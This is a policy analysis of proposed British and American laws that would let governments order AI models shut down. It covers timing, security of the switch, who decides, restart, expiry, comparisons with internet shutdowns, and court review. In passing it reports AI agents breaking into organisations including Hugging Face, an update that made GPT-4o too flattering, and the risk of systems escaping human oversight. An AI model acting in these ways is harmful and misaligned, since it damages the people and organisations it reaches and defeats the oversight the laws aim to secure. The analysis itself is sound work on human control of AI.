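Shared buildings create a problem of control as well as damage. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The original developer's licence limits what the firm may sell, but doesn't give the developer a way to switch off the adapted agent. Only the firm and the data centre can do that, so an order to the original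 developer would not stop the agent.

### Customers who cannot do without the service

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few businesses had come to depend on either by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that other firms have built into their products, and that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths.

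The paper recommends that developers agree a fallback with safety-critical customers and write it into their contracts. Those customers might keep their access while others lose it, return to an earlier model, use ordinary software or hand the work to people. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans could hand the work to people only if enough radiologists were available. The paper also warns that for some tasks a fallback is riskier than limiting the use of AI from the start. No shutdown clause could solve the problem for a power company that could not run its network without a particular model.

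The June order was less damaging than it could have been because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Many customers could presumably switch to one of them. An order against a developer's entire service would remove that option. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to have their own plan for a shutdown. This is sensible whether or not any of the bills passes, since an ordinary fault can also stop a service.

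Neither text requires customers to prepare for a shutdown. The American bill requires the Secretary to consider a move to a backup, among other measures, but only the developer would have to make this possible. Hospitals and power companies already have to plan for other emergencies, and a drafter could require those plans to cover the loss of an AI supplier.

### How long a stop takes

No published exercise appears to have timed a government-ordered shutdown of a leading model from when the order arrives to when the last copy stops running. The available evidence comes from company surveys and a few real events.

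The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies whether they had recently tested switching back to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI said they had, but neither reported a full live emergency drill. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, said it had done both the test and a drill. OpenAI described its procedures without ticking any of the listed items, and Anthropic supplied links to its policies. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta. These are the companies' own statements, and none includes a measured time.

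OpenAI told the institute that in 2025 it used its mechanism for returning to an earlier model, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. According to the company's account, published that May, the full change took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. That is twice the survey's limit, although nobody was in danger and replacing a model is slower than switching one off.

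The June order gives a better idea of how quickly a company can act in an emergency. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and announced late that evening that it was disabling both models. The report appeared at 12:25 am, so the company took at most about seven hours to decide and begin, and perhaps far fewer. But it was closing a service, and the order did not require it to stop every internal copy. The models were also behaving normally, and staff could give the shutdown their full attention.

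After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The 30-minute rule is relevant to drafters because activity stops by default when people are unsure. This default is much easier to accept for one agent inside a company than for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

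Exercises would replace some of this guesswork. NC12 would have required data centre operators to hold them regularly, to check that they could safely receive and carry out a direction. The American bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but not to practise doing so. Its timetable is also odd, because the compulsory rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, while the voluntary standards on how to shut down a model are due within 180 days. Another American bill, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act introduced in September, would have the standards agency NIST develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. Exercises could test against those guidelines.

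ControlAI has suggested a far more ambitious drill, in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months and companies that did not take part would be penalised. This would be a realistic test and would quickly show which hospitals had no working backup, but it would also cause some of the damage the drill is meant to prevent. Shutting down services one region at a time, with warning, would reveal nearly as much at less risk.

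In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on the industry's planning for the political aftermath of a disaster. A useful technical exercise would rehearse a shutdown order and record how long the company took to authenticate it, stop the last copy, move essential customers to a backup and restart safely. Regulators could publish the times without revealing how the controls work.

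### The switch as a target

The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, opposes forcing companies to build switches into their AI systems. A switch would most plausibly cause a disaster if an attacker gained control of it. As hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, a hostile state that could shut down a leading model at a chosen moment would have a powerful weapon, because it would not need to break into each organisation separately.

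The objection is stronger against some designs than others. Companies can already switch off their own models, and attackers can already try to take over those controls. The American bill would make companies maintain the controls but would not connect the government to them, so a person at the company would still receive and check each order. This design adds a modest risk. A button in a government office that directly stopped computers at several companies would add a much larger one, because someone who stole access to it could disable them all. The CrowdStrike failure showed how much damage a single trusted channel can do even without an attacker.

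NC12 is closer to the American design than to one that gives ministers direct control, because it requires only secure channels for the minister's messages. But the regulations would settle the details, and the clause would not stop ministers from choosing direct control.

One safeguard is to require more than one official to approve an order. Suppose that each authorised official has a 1% chance of losing their credentials to an attacker in a given year, and a 95% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. A system that relies on a single official has those same odds. If any two of three officials must approve, and their failures are independent, the chance that an attacker gets enough credentials falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of reaching enough officials rises to about 99.3%. Real failures are seldom independent, since the same attack might compromise all three accounts, so the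 officials should use different equipment in different places.

Confirmation by telephone or in person takes a few minutes but protects against somebody who has broken into the computer network. A convincing imitation of an official's voice could defeat it, so both sides should also have a code that they never store on the network.

A third protection is to limit what a command can do. A channel that can suspend one named model for 24 hours is far less useful to an attacker than one that can delete weights or turn off safeguards. According to Axios, Salesforce already sells a narrow control that can stop a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a whole company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

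Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop a model even if its operator refused to act. But an attacker who disabled the licensing system might stop every chip that depended on it. The think tank says the existing technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass it. Until that work is done, a legislature would be unwise to require such chips in computers that hospitals use.

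### Telling users, keeping records and checking the result

The American bill requires the company to tell every operator and user, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. It does not specify whom to tell first, which matters when a company has only minutes to notify millions of users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers, for whom an email and a public announcement may be enough.

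Notice can also alert an attacker. If the company has traced an attack to one account, an immediate message would give the attacker a chance to destroy evidence or move to another service. The bill's words "to the extent practicable" might justify a delay, but it would be safer for the bill to say explicitly that the company may withhold notice from a suspect for a short, fixed period.

The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry, so it cannot destroy a dangerous model while the order applies, although the 2023 paper lists that as an option. Keeping the weights is usually right, because investigators need them to find the fault and the company may be able to repair the model. But a preserved copy of a dangerous model may attract thieves, and the bill does not require the company to keep it offline or limit who can open it. Congress could add both requirements. Telemetry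 may include users' private conversations, so the law should restrict what officials can do with it. NC12 imposes no duty to preserve anything, so the operator of a closed data centre might overwrite useful logs while getting ready to reopen.

Once the company confirms that it has obeyed, the Secretary must check this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or some other forensic review. Because this duty arises only "upon a confirmation", the Secretary could investigate a company that never confirmed but would not have to. The duty should instead begin when the deadline in the order passes, and should have its own deadline.

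It is easier to verify that a data centre has shut down than that a model has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that officials can confirm a data centre's shutdown from outside by measuring the electricity it draws, or perhaps with thermal cameras. If the order covers only one model at a busy shared site, the site's electricity use will hardly change, so an inspector will have to look at what the computers are running. The inspector must also know about every other site that hosts the model.

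### Penalties for disobeying

Under the American bill, a company that broke the general rules, for example by having no working shutdown control, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Breaking the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. The higher limit covers disobeying the order as well as failing to preserve records, notify users or give the required confirmation. The Secretary would have to consider the company's culpability, its past violations, its good-faith efforts and whether it reported the violation voluntarily.

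Whether $20 million a day is a severe penalty depends on the company's revenue. A company that only just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum penalty, keep the model running and still be better off. A limit based on turnover, like the one for clause 43 of the British Bill, would avoid this.

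The penalty is also too slow to stop an emergency, because the company must first be offered a hearing. The Attorney General can ask a district court for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction. A company that ignored a court order would risk much more than a fine, but going to court also takes time.

The bill also does not count a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a missing form, but if a company received an emergency order and its shutdown control failed, it could repair the control four weeks later and argue that it had never broken the law. Congress should exclude emergency orders from this rule.

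NC12 would have made it a crime to break the duties on data centre operators, including those on equipment, channels, exercises and restarting. It sets no maximum punishment and provides no defence for an operator that took all reasonable steps. The offence may not cover refusing to shut down, because it applies to requirements in the regulations about data centre operators, while the minister's direction comes from a separate part of the clause. Ministers could include a duty to obey the direction in those regulations, since the list of requirements is open-ended. But a drafter should put the duty in the clause itself, because the offence most obviously needs to cover disobeying the order.

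### Restarting the system and ending the order

Restarting may be more dangerous than it looks, because the company will be losing money every day and under pressure from customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside experts involved in testing it. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that they do not restart early for fear of having to pay compensation.

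NC12 would have required a data centre's operator to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. This is a good start, but NC12 would not have required any review before the restart of an AI system that a minister had shut down on its own. If the minister had closed the whole data centre, the operator and every other tenant might have had to wait for a developer to repair the model. The data centre should be able to reopen as soon as the operator has isolated the dangerous model, and the developer should have to meet the conditions for restarting the model itself.

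The American bill has no restart conditions, so a company could obey an order to stop without knowing what would allow it to start again. Chinese law treats recovery as a distinct phase of any emergency, after preparation, warning and response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted the same four phases for AI.

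A restart can happen in stages. The company might first run the repaired model on isolated computers, then open it to a small group of customers and finally to everyone, with closer monitoring than before. The Commerce Department also lifted its June restrictions in stages.

Neither NC12 nor the American bill limits how long an order can last, although comparable powers over infrastructure in Australia and the United States expire after 20 and 15 days unless officials renew them. Without a limit, an order continues through inertia, and the company has to persuade the government or a court to end it. A clause might provide:

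> A direction ceases to have effect seven days after the Secretary of State gives it. The Secretary of State may renew it for up to seven days at a time, after considering any evidence gathered since the last decision and whether a less restrictive measure would now be enough. The Secretary of State must decide any request to restart the system within 72 hours, and must give reasons for a refusal.

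Seven days is a compromise: most companies could find out what went wrong in that time, but many could not repair it, so officials would often have to renew the order. The deadline for answering restart requests prevents the government from leaving a company waiting indefinitely for permission to switch the model back on after the order expires.

Automatic expiry could allow a company to lawfully restart a model that was still dangerous if officials missed the date or a minister resigned that week. The statute could reduce this risk by requiring the company to give 48 hours' notice before any restart, including after an order has expired.

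## Choosing who gives the order and who supervises them

Both main proposals give the decision to a member of the government. NC12 gives it to the Secretary of State alone. The AI Kill Switch Act gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must act through the director of the cyber security agency CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A legislature could instead require two office-holders to agree, or give the decision to an independent regulator or a judge.

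### Five possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Protection against political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minister | Minutes, if officials can reach the minister | Depends on the officials | Weak beforehand, though the legislature can demand an explanation later |
| A minister who must consult | Perhaps an hour or two | Better, if the law names the right advisers | Weak, since the minister can reject the advice |
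| Two office-holders who must agree | As fast as the slower of the two | Better, if they bring different knowledge | Good only if neither depends on the other |
| An independent regulator | Hours, if it has staff on duty at night | Good, if it employs AI specialists | Fairly strong, but voters cannot remove it |
| A judge on urgent application | Hours | Poor, since the judge relies on the evidence presented | Strong |

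The best argument for having a minister give the order is that a shutdown can involve a choice between harms, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. For example, stopping an attack on the power grid might mean cutting off a hospital's records, and knowledge of AI does not settle which matters more.

A minister may also have political reasons to choose badly. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. After a frightening incident, a politician could gain from ordering a shutdown that the evidence did not justify. But Britain's technology department tries to attract AI investment, so its minister might instead wait too long to close a data centre that the government had just publicly welcomed.

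A duty to consult gives the minister better information but does little to restrain them. A duty to obtain agreement is stronger. Australia, for example, requires three ministers to agree before its signals agency may work on a company's computers. But ministers in one cabinet depend on the same prime minister, so requiring a second minister's agreement protects better against a mistake than against a decision the whole government wants.

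An independent regulator would be harder to pressure. In Britain, the candidates include Ofcom and the AI Security Institute. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes Lord Clement-Jones's proposal to give the institute standards, inspection and enforcement powers. Ministers would still have some control over Ofcom, because the Bill lets the Secretary of State direct the cyber security regulators, a power that MPs discussed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026). In the United States, an agency's independence depends on whether Congress may stop a president from dismissing its head at will. The Trump administration disputed Congress's power to do so in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

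In California, judges already authorise a related kind of shutdown. In August 2011 BART, a transit agency in the San Francisco area, cut mobile phone service in several stations to disrupt a protest against its police. Two years later the state passed a law that generally requires a government body to get a court order before it interrupts communications on public safety grounds. In an extreme emergency officials may act first, but they must then promptly apply to a court. This model is weaker for AI because a judge asked for an urgent order in the middle of the night would know little about the system and would probably hear only the government's account.

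Britain combines a minister and a judge when its intelligence agencies want to intercept communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. An urgent warrant takes effect immediately, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and the warrant lapses if the commissioner refuses. A shutdown clause could copy this arrangement:

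> The Secretary of State must decide personally whether to give a direction. A direction ceases to have effect 72 hours after the Secretary of State gives it, unless a Judicial Commissioner has approved it.

The minister could still act within minutes, and a commissioner whom the minister cannot dismiss would examine the reasons soon afterwards. The commissioner would need technical advisers from outside the minister's department, or the commissioner's decision would rest on the same briefing as the minister's.

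### What the two texts leave open

NC12 gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any minister who holds that rank, so the technology, defence or home secretary could use it. This helps if one of them is unreachable, but it doesn't settle which of them has to prepare for an emergency. A government amendment on the House of Lords list would extend clause 43, the Bill's national security power, to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. The Chancellor and a Secretary of State could each use that power without the other.

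British courts also normally allow civil servants to take decisions in a minister's name. They make exceptions for some serious powers, but a company might have to go to court to find out whether the power to order a shutdown is one of them. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted the wording of the law and held that a 1973 order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, was invalid because the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. Stating in the law that the minister must decide on shutdown orders "personally" would settle the matter.

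Sobel's NC12 would let the minister designate people to use its enforcement powers, including the power to close premises. It sets no minimum rank for them and does not require them to be officials, so they could be much more junior than a minister.

The American bill's choice of advisers is mostly sensible. CISA specialises in protecting networks, while the government's AI testers work in the Commerce Department, and the intelligence agencies may know who is behind an attack. But the list of advisers omits the health and energy departments, which would know most about the damage a shutdown could do. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so Congress should check that it still has enough people for the job.

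Lieu's proposal includes no exception to the duty to consult, even when the Secretary must act within minutes. If the Secretary could not reach the Director of National Intelligence, a company might argue that the order was unlawful. Congress could let the Secretary issue the order first and consult within a few hours.

The bill would require a finding that a covered incident had occurred, but the president can dismiss everyone involved in that finding: the Secretary, the CISA director and both of the officials they consult. The bill therefore does little to address the suspicion of favouritism that surrounded the June order, which the Commerce Department issued while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

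### Reports to Parliament and Congress

NC12 has the stronger reporting rules. Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to lay before Parliament a report containing the direction and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The minister would have to defend the order in public while people still remembered the incident.

NC12 requires a debate on the direction "as soon as is reasonably practicable" but does not require a vote, so the direction would remain in force even if every speaker opposed it. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, lapse unless both Houses approve them. That Act also requires Parliament to meet within days if it is in recess, whereas under NC12 the debate on a shutdown ordered in late July might wait until September.

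The reporting duty has another gap because it applies only to shutdown directions. If the minister or a designated person closed a building under the enforcement powers, the operator would receive written reasons, but no one would have to report the closure to Parliament. A government could try to avoid a debate by using those powers instead of a shutdown direction.

NC12 also has no exception for secret information. A minister who relied on an intelligence source could not safely publish the full reasons, and would probably write something too vague to be useful. Ministers have already faced this problem with clause 43. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) quotes a letter of 19 February in which the minister said the government would lay directions before Parliament by default, but that "alternative options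 for scrutiny could be used" where national security prevented this. A drafter could make this a firm rule by requiring a public summary and a full report to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can examine secret material in private.

The six-monthly reports would cover the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies, including attacks by states, the hacking abilities of autonomous AI, and systems that could escape human oversight. MPs would learn from them how the threat was changing, but NC12 does not require the reports to cover how ministers had used the power or whether an earlier shutdown had worked.

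Under the American bill, the Secretary would have to report to Congress "upon an order". The report would have to identify the company, the actions ordered and the determination that a covered incident had occurred. "Upon" suggests promptness, but the bill sets no deadline, so the Secretary could take months. The bill does not require the report to assess whether the order helped or what harm it caused.

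Congress could set a 48-hour deadline for reporting a shutdown order to it, the same limit the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets for a president to report sending troops into hostilities. Even then, members who opposed the order would find it hard to cancel, because they would need to pass a new law and the president could veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress did not override him. If shutdown orders expired automatically, the government would have to justify extending them, and opponents would not need a majority to end them.

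### Leaving the power to regulations

NC12 leaves the shutdown power to regulations under section 29, so the minister who would hold the power would also write many of its rules. NC12 itself defines an emergency and sets the duty to report. The minister would decide in the regulations how long a shutdown lasts, whether the minister must consider milder measures and whether anyone else must agree.

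Parliament has much less control over regulations than over a bill. MPs and peers can propose changes to every line of a bill, but they normally have to accept or reject regulations as a whole. A Lords committee report lists this "all or nothing" choice among the limitations of parliamentary oversight. They nearly always accept, and the Commons did not reject any regulations between 1980 and 2024. If ministers used regulations to create a shutdown power with no time limit, MPs who wanted a limit could not add one. They would have to reject the whole power or rely on a promise from ministers.

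The government defends section 29 by arguing that threats change faster than Parliament can pass Acts. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29*, the minister told MPs that the power was "not a carte blanche" and that ministers could use it only to strengthen the cyber security and resilience of the country's most critical activities. That limit is real, but it fits a shutdown power awkwardly, because closing a data centre makes its own services less available and lawyers might dispute whether that strengthens resilience. NC12 probably avoids the problem by expressly allowing the regulations.

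The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines this kind of choice for every bill. It must report whether a bill delegates lawmaking inappropriately or with too little parliamentary scrutiny, under the terms of reference printed in its *4th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021). The committee covered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in its *7th Report*, published on 21 July 2026.

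Lord Clement-Jones tabled two amendments in response to the committee's recommendations, according to the explanatory statements in the House of Lords list. Each would remove a power for the minister to change the Act by regulations. One power would let the minister alter the requirements for consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of codes of practice. The other would let the minister alter what the government's reports on the legislation had to cover. Ministers could use either power to weaken the rules that Parliament had made for supervising them.

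NC12 is better than those two clauses because it puts the seven-day report and the debate in the Act. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* reports that the Lords Constitution Committee accepted that regulations were needed for detail but criticised broad powers that let ministers decide policy, especially when ministers used them to create criminal offences. NC12 still has this fault, because Parliament would make it an offence to break the regulations without knowing what they prohibited.

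Companies also have a practical reason to dislike this, because a data centre operator deciding where to build cannot assess a shutdown power that ministers have not yet written. The industry body techUK (2026) complained that the Bill as a whole relied heavily on later regulations to define its scope and what would be proportionate.

The Act should set out the trigger, the decision-maker, the time limits and the reporting duties, and leave technical matters such as communication channels and exercises to regulations. It should also create the shutdown power directly, because NC12 has no fast procedure for making the regulations if an emergency occurs before they are in place.

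The government has proposed such a procedure for related powers in the same Bill. In urgent cases, ministers could make regulations naming new kinds of company that may receive national security directions, and those regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28 days would not include any time when either House is adjourned for more than four days. Regulations made at the start of a six-week summer recess could therefore last about ten weeks without a vote.

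### How governments have used internet shutdowns

No government has a long record of shutting down AI systems, but many have ordered telephone and internet companies to cut off their customers. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. Its count includes blocks on major platforms as well as complete blackouts. Conflict was the most common reason in 2024, followed by protests, and some governments cut the internet during school exams to stop cheating.

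India is the most useful comparison because it is a democracy with written rules and active courts. Access Now counted 84 internet shutdowns there in 2024, more than in any other democracy. Under 2017 rules, a senior civil servant in the central or a state home department could suspend telecom services in a public emergency or for public safety. A committee of other senior officials had to review each order within five working days.

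In August 2019 the authorities cut off communications in Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the shutdown. In *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India* (2020), India's Supreme Court held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, that orders had to be necessary and proportionate, and that officials had to publish them so that people could challenge them. The court told the government to review the Kashmir orders but did not restore the service, and fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021.

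The government added a 15-day limit to its rules in November 2020. But Access Now counted 121 shutdowns in India in 2019, 109 in 2020, 106 in 2021, 84 in 2022 and 116 in 2023. States might have ordered more without the judgment, but it did not end the practice. Human Rights Watch found that 18 Indian states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them did not publish the orders. A parliamentary committee reported in 2021 that the national government kept no record of shutdowns.

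Officials also got round the time limit. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months by repeatedly renewing orders that lasted only a few days. The seven-day direction proposed above would have the same weakness if the same minister could renew it without anyone else's approval.

Internet shutdowns are an imperfect comparison for AI shutdowns. Governments often cut the internet to stop people organising or sharing pictures of violence, and shutting down an AI model would usually do less to stop either. The company receiving the order would generally be rich enough to fight it, unlike most people affected by an internet shutdown. Many countries in Access Now's count also have weaker courts and legislatures than Britain or the United States.

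A shutdown power does not inevitably lead to frequent use. Since 2003, British ministers have been able to order Ofcom to suspend a communications network or service to protect the public or national security, and there is no publicly known case of them doing so. After the riots of August 2011, David Cameron told MPs that the government was considering whether to stop people using social media to plan violence, but ministers soon dropped the idea.

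The closest parallel with India is probably in smaller measures, such as slowing a model or blocking some of its answers. A government could benefit from doing this before an election as more people get news and advice from AI models. India's experience suggests that officials come to treat an emergency power as routine when using it has few consequences for them, the grounds are broad and only other officials review it. The "public safety" ground in India's rules is broader than anything in NC12, but not clearly broader than the American bill's loss-of-control ground, which could cover everyday software faults.

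### The American dispute of 2010 and 2011

In June 2010, US Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. A new office in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered emergency measures at power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure. Critics called the proposal an "internet kill switch". Lieberman reinforced this label by saying on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same.

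The bill was narrower than its name suggested. Officials would have had to use the least disruptive means feasible, and measures would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended them. After changes in committee, the bill would also have required Congress to approve any measure lasting more than 120 days. The sponsors argued that the president already had a broader power to close communication facilities under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, and that their bill would replace it with a more precise one.

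In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access in the country during mass protests, which made the American proposal much harder to defend. In February, the senators introduced a revised bill with "Internet Freedom" in its title and an explicit statement that no federal official could shut down the internet. Neither version became law.

Opponents had good reason to worry about how a future president might read the bill. But its defeat left section 706 without any of the proposed limits. Opponents of a shutdown power for AI face the same problem, since defeating Lieu's bill would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one in June. Supporters could learn from the revised bill and state in the text what officials may never do, such as shut down a model because of the political opinions in its answers. That would reassure people more than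 a promise that no one intends to do it.

### Expiry dates, publication and an independent reviewer

Neither text sets a date on which the power itself, as opposed to a single order made under it, would end. A legislature can make a power lapse after a few years unless it votes to keep it. This makes sense for AI because today's definitions may soon be obsolete.

Parliament put a time limit on the powers in the 2011 Act that lets the Home Secretary restrict terrorism suspects. They last five years at a time, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists a draft order to continue them again. Renewal can become a formality. The earlier power to make control orders needed Parliament's approval every year, and Parliament always gave it until the 2011 Act replaced that power. But in March 2020 an American power to collect business records in terrorism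 investigations lapsed because Congress could not agree on terms for renewing it.

Three years would be a reasonable period before a shutdown power expires. Peers have tried to shorten the gap between the government's reports on the Bill from five years to three or two. The companies' duty to maintain shutdown controls should continue after the power expires, because otherwise they would have little reason to invest in the equipment as the expiry date approached.

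Publishing each order would let outsiders compare cases and notice if one company was treated more harshly than its rivals. The British government has recently moved towards more secrecy. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the August proposal for directions about risky suppliers as an adaptation of the powers used against Huawei, with some transparency rules removed. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the direction, but not the supplier it concerned. They could leave out anything that might harm national security or unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests.

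The American bill does not require orders to be published, but a large shutdown would be hard to keep secret because the company must try to notify every user. An order against one account, or one that quietly slowed a model, might never become public. To avoid India's problem of unpublished orders, the statute could make an order lapse after 48 hours unless the government had published notice of it. If publication would help an attacker, the Judicial Commissioner could allow a short delay.

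An independent reviewer could examine the secret documents behind a shutdown order. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer outside the government, can read such documents and publishes regular reports, but cannot overturn decisions. In 2014 the reviewer, David Anderson, recommended a stricter standard of proof for restricting terrorism suspects, and Parliament adopted it the next year. Parliament lowered the standard in 2021, although a later reviewer, Jonathan Hall, had doubted that this was necessary. A reviewer can therefore improve a law when the government is willing to listen, and can give the government's critics better evidence when it is not.

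A reviewer for AI shutdowns would need engineers as well as lawyers, and access to both the company's and the government's records. A report within 60 days of each order could compare what officials believed at the time with what investigators later found. The reviewer should also examine cases where officials recommended a shutdown but the minister refused, because neither text requires anyone to tell the legislature about them.

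## Providing for hearings, court review and compensation

An emergency shutdown order has to take effect before the company can argue against it, because hearing the company's case could easily take longer than the emergency lasts. Fairness then depends on how soon the company learns the government's reasons, who hears its response, whether a court can cancel the order, and who pays if the government was wrong. Approval by a Judicial Commissioner would provide only part of this protection, since the commissioner might not hear from the company.

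### The appeal timetable in the American bill

Under Lieu's bill, a company has 48 hours after an order to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider it, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a failure to decide counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days after the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) to review it.

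The 48-hour deadline is tight, because the engineers who could show the order was a mistake will be busy carrying it out. The bill gives a company no right to petition the Secretary again if it finds the real cause on the fourth day or repairs the model on the tenth. The Secretary might agree informally to look at new evidence, but a better rule would let the company petition whenever the facts change.

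Counting the Secretary's silence as a refusal helps the company. American courts often treat an agency's decision as unfinished while the same company is asking the agency to reconsider it, so a Secretary who never answered could otherwise hold up a lawsuit. Under the bill, the company could go to court after five days at most. But a refusal by silence comes without reasons, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons for the original order either. Congress should require written reasons within hours, since neither the company nor a judge can test an unexplained decision.

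The petition also lets a company get its evidence into the record. An appeals court normally works from the written record of the agency's decision and hears no witnesses. If a company's telemetry shows that the alarm was false, the judges may never consider it unless the company has already submitted it to the Secretary. A company that missed the 48-hour deadline could still sue, but without its best evidence in the record.

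Under the bill, a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order. The bill does not address whether the court can suspend it, but nothing in the bill appears to remove the power federal appeals courts normally have to suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge. Before doing so, they weigh the company's chance of winning, the lasting harm it would otherwise suffer, the harm to others and the public interest.

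### The High Court route in NC12

NC12 gives the court wider powers on review, but probably not for the most important order. In the text published by UK Parliament, the High Court may make "any order it thinks fit", including one confirming, varying or cancelling requirements or awarding compensation. For example, a judge could replace an order to close a building with one to switch off a single tenant's machines.

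Subsection (1) of the clause deals with the shutdown direction, and subsection (6) with the separate enforcement powers, including the power to close premises. Under subsection (7), the minister must give reasons and tell the company about its right to go to the High Court where someone has used "powers under subsection (6)". The court's powers in subsection (8) apply to applications under subsection (7). Neither subsection (7) nor subsection (8) mentions a direction under subsection (1).

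| | Shutdown direction, subsection (1) | Enforcement closure, subsection (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | An AI security or operational emergency | Reasonable belief in a past, present or coming breach of duty |
| Written reasons for the company | Not mentioned | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Application to the High Court | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Compensation | Not mentioned | If the court orders it |

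An operator could therefore ask for compensation if officials closed it for skipping an emergency exercise, but would have no express right to do so if the minister closed it in a real emergency because of a tenant's model. Ministers could add that right in regulations, but NC12 does not require them to.

This gap could even give operators a reason to disobey. If the regulations made it an offence to ignore a direction, officials could use subsection (6) to close the premises of an operator that refused to shut down. That operator would then have a route to the High Court that an obedient one lacked. Sobel presumably did not intend this, and he could fix it by extending subsection (7) to directions.

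The route also sets no deadline for the company to apply or for the court to decide, and it leaves open whether a closure continues while the court considers the case. The court may add requirements, so a company that applies could end up worse off.

### When the American Constitution requires a hearing first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person or company of liberty or property "without due process of law". That usually means notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set the test that judges still use to decide how much of a hearing the government must give, and when. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on written evidence, and he argued that they should have held a full hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing these factors:

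- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Five years later, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Court considered a power very like a shutdown order. A 1977 Act required federal officials to halt surface coal mining at once if it immediately endangered the public or was likely to cause significant and imminent environmental harm. Mine owners objected that officials could close their mines without a hearing. The Court upheld the power because an emergency justified acting before a hearing, the Act's criteria were specific enough to reduce the risk of mistakes, and owners could get a prompt hearing and court review afterwards.

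| | Mining Act upheld in *Hodel* | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for stopping | Immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm | A covered incident that has occurred |
| Answer to an urgent request | Within five days | Within five days, but silence counts as refusal |
| Hearing | Order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine | None before or after the order |
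| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |

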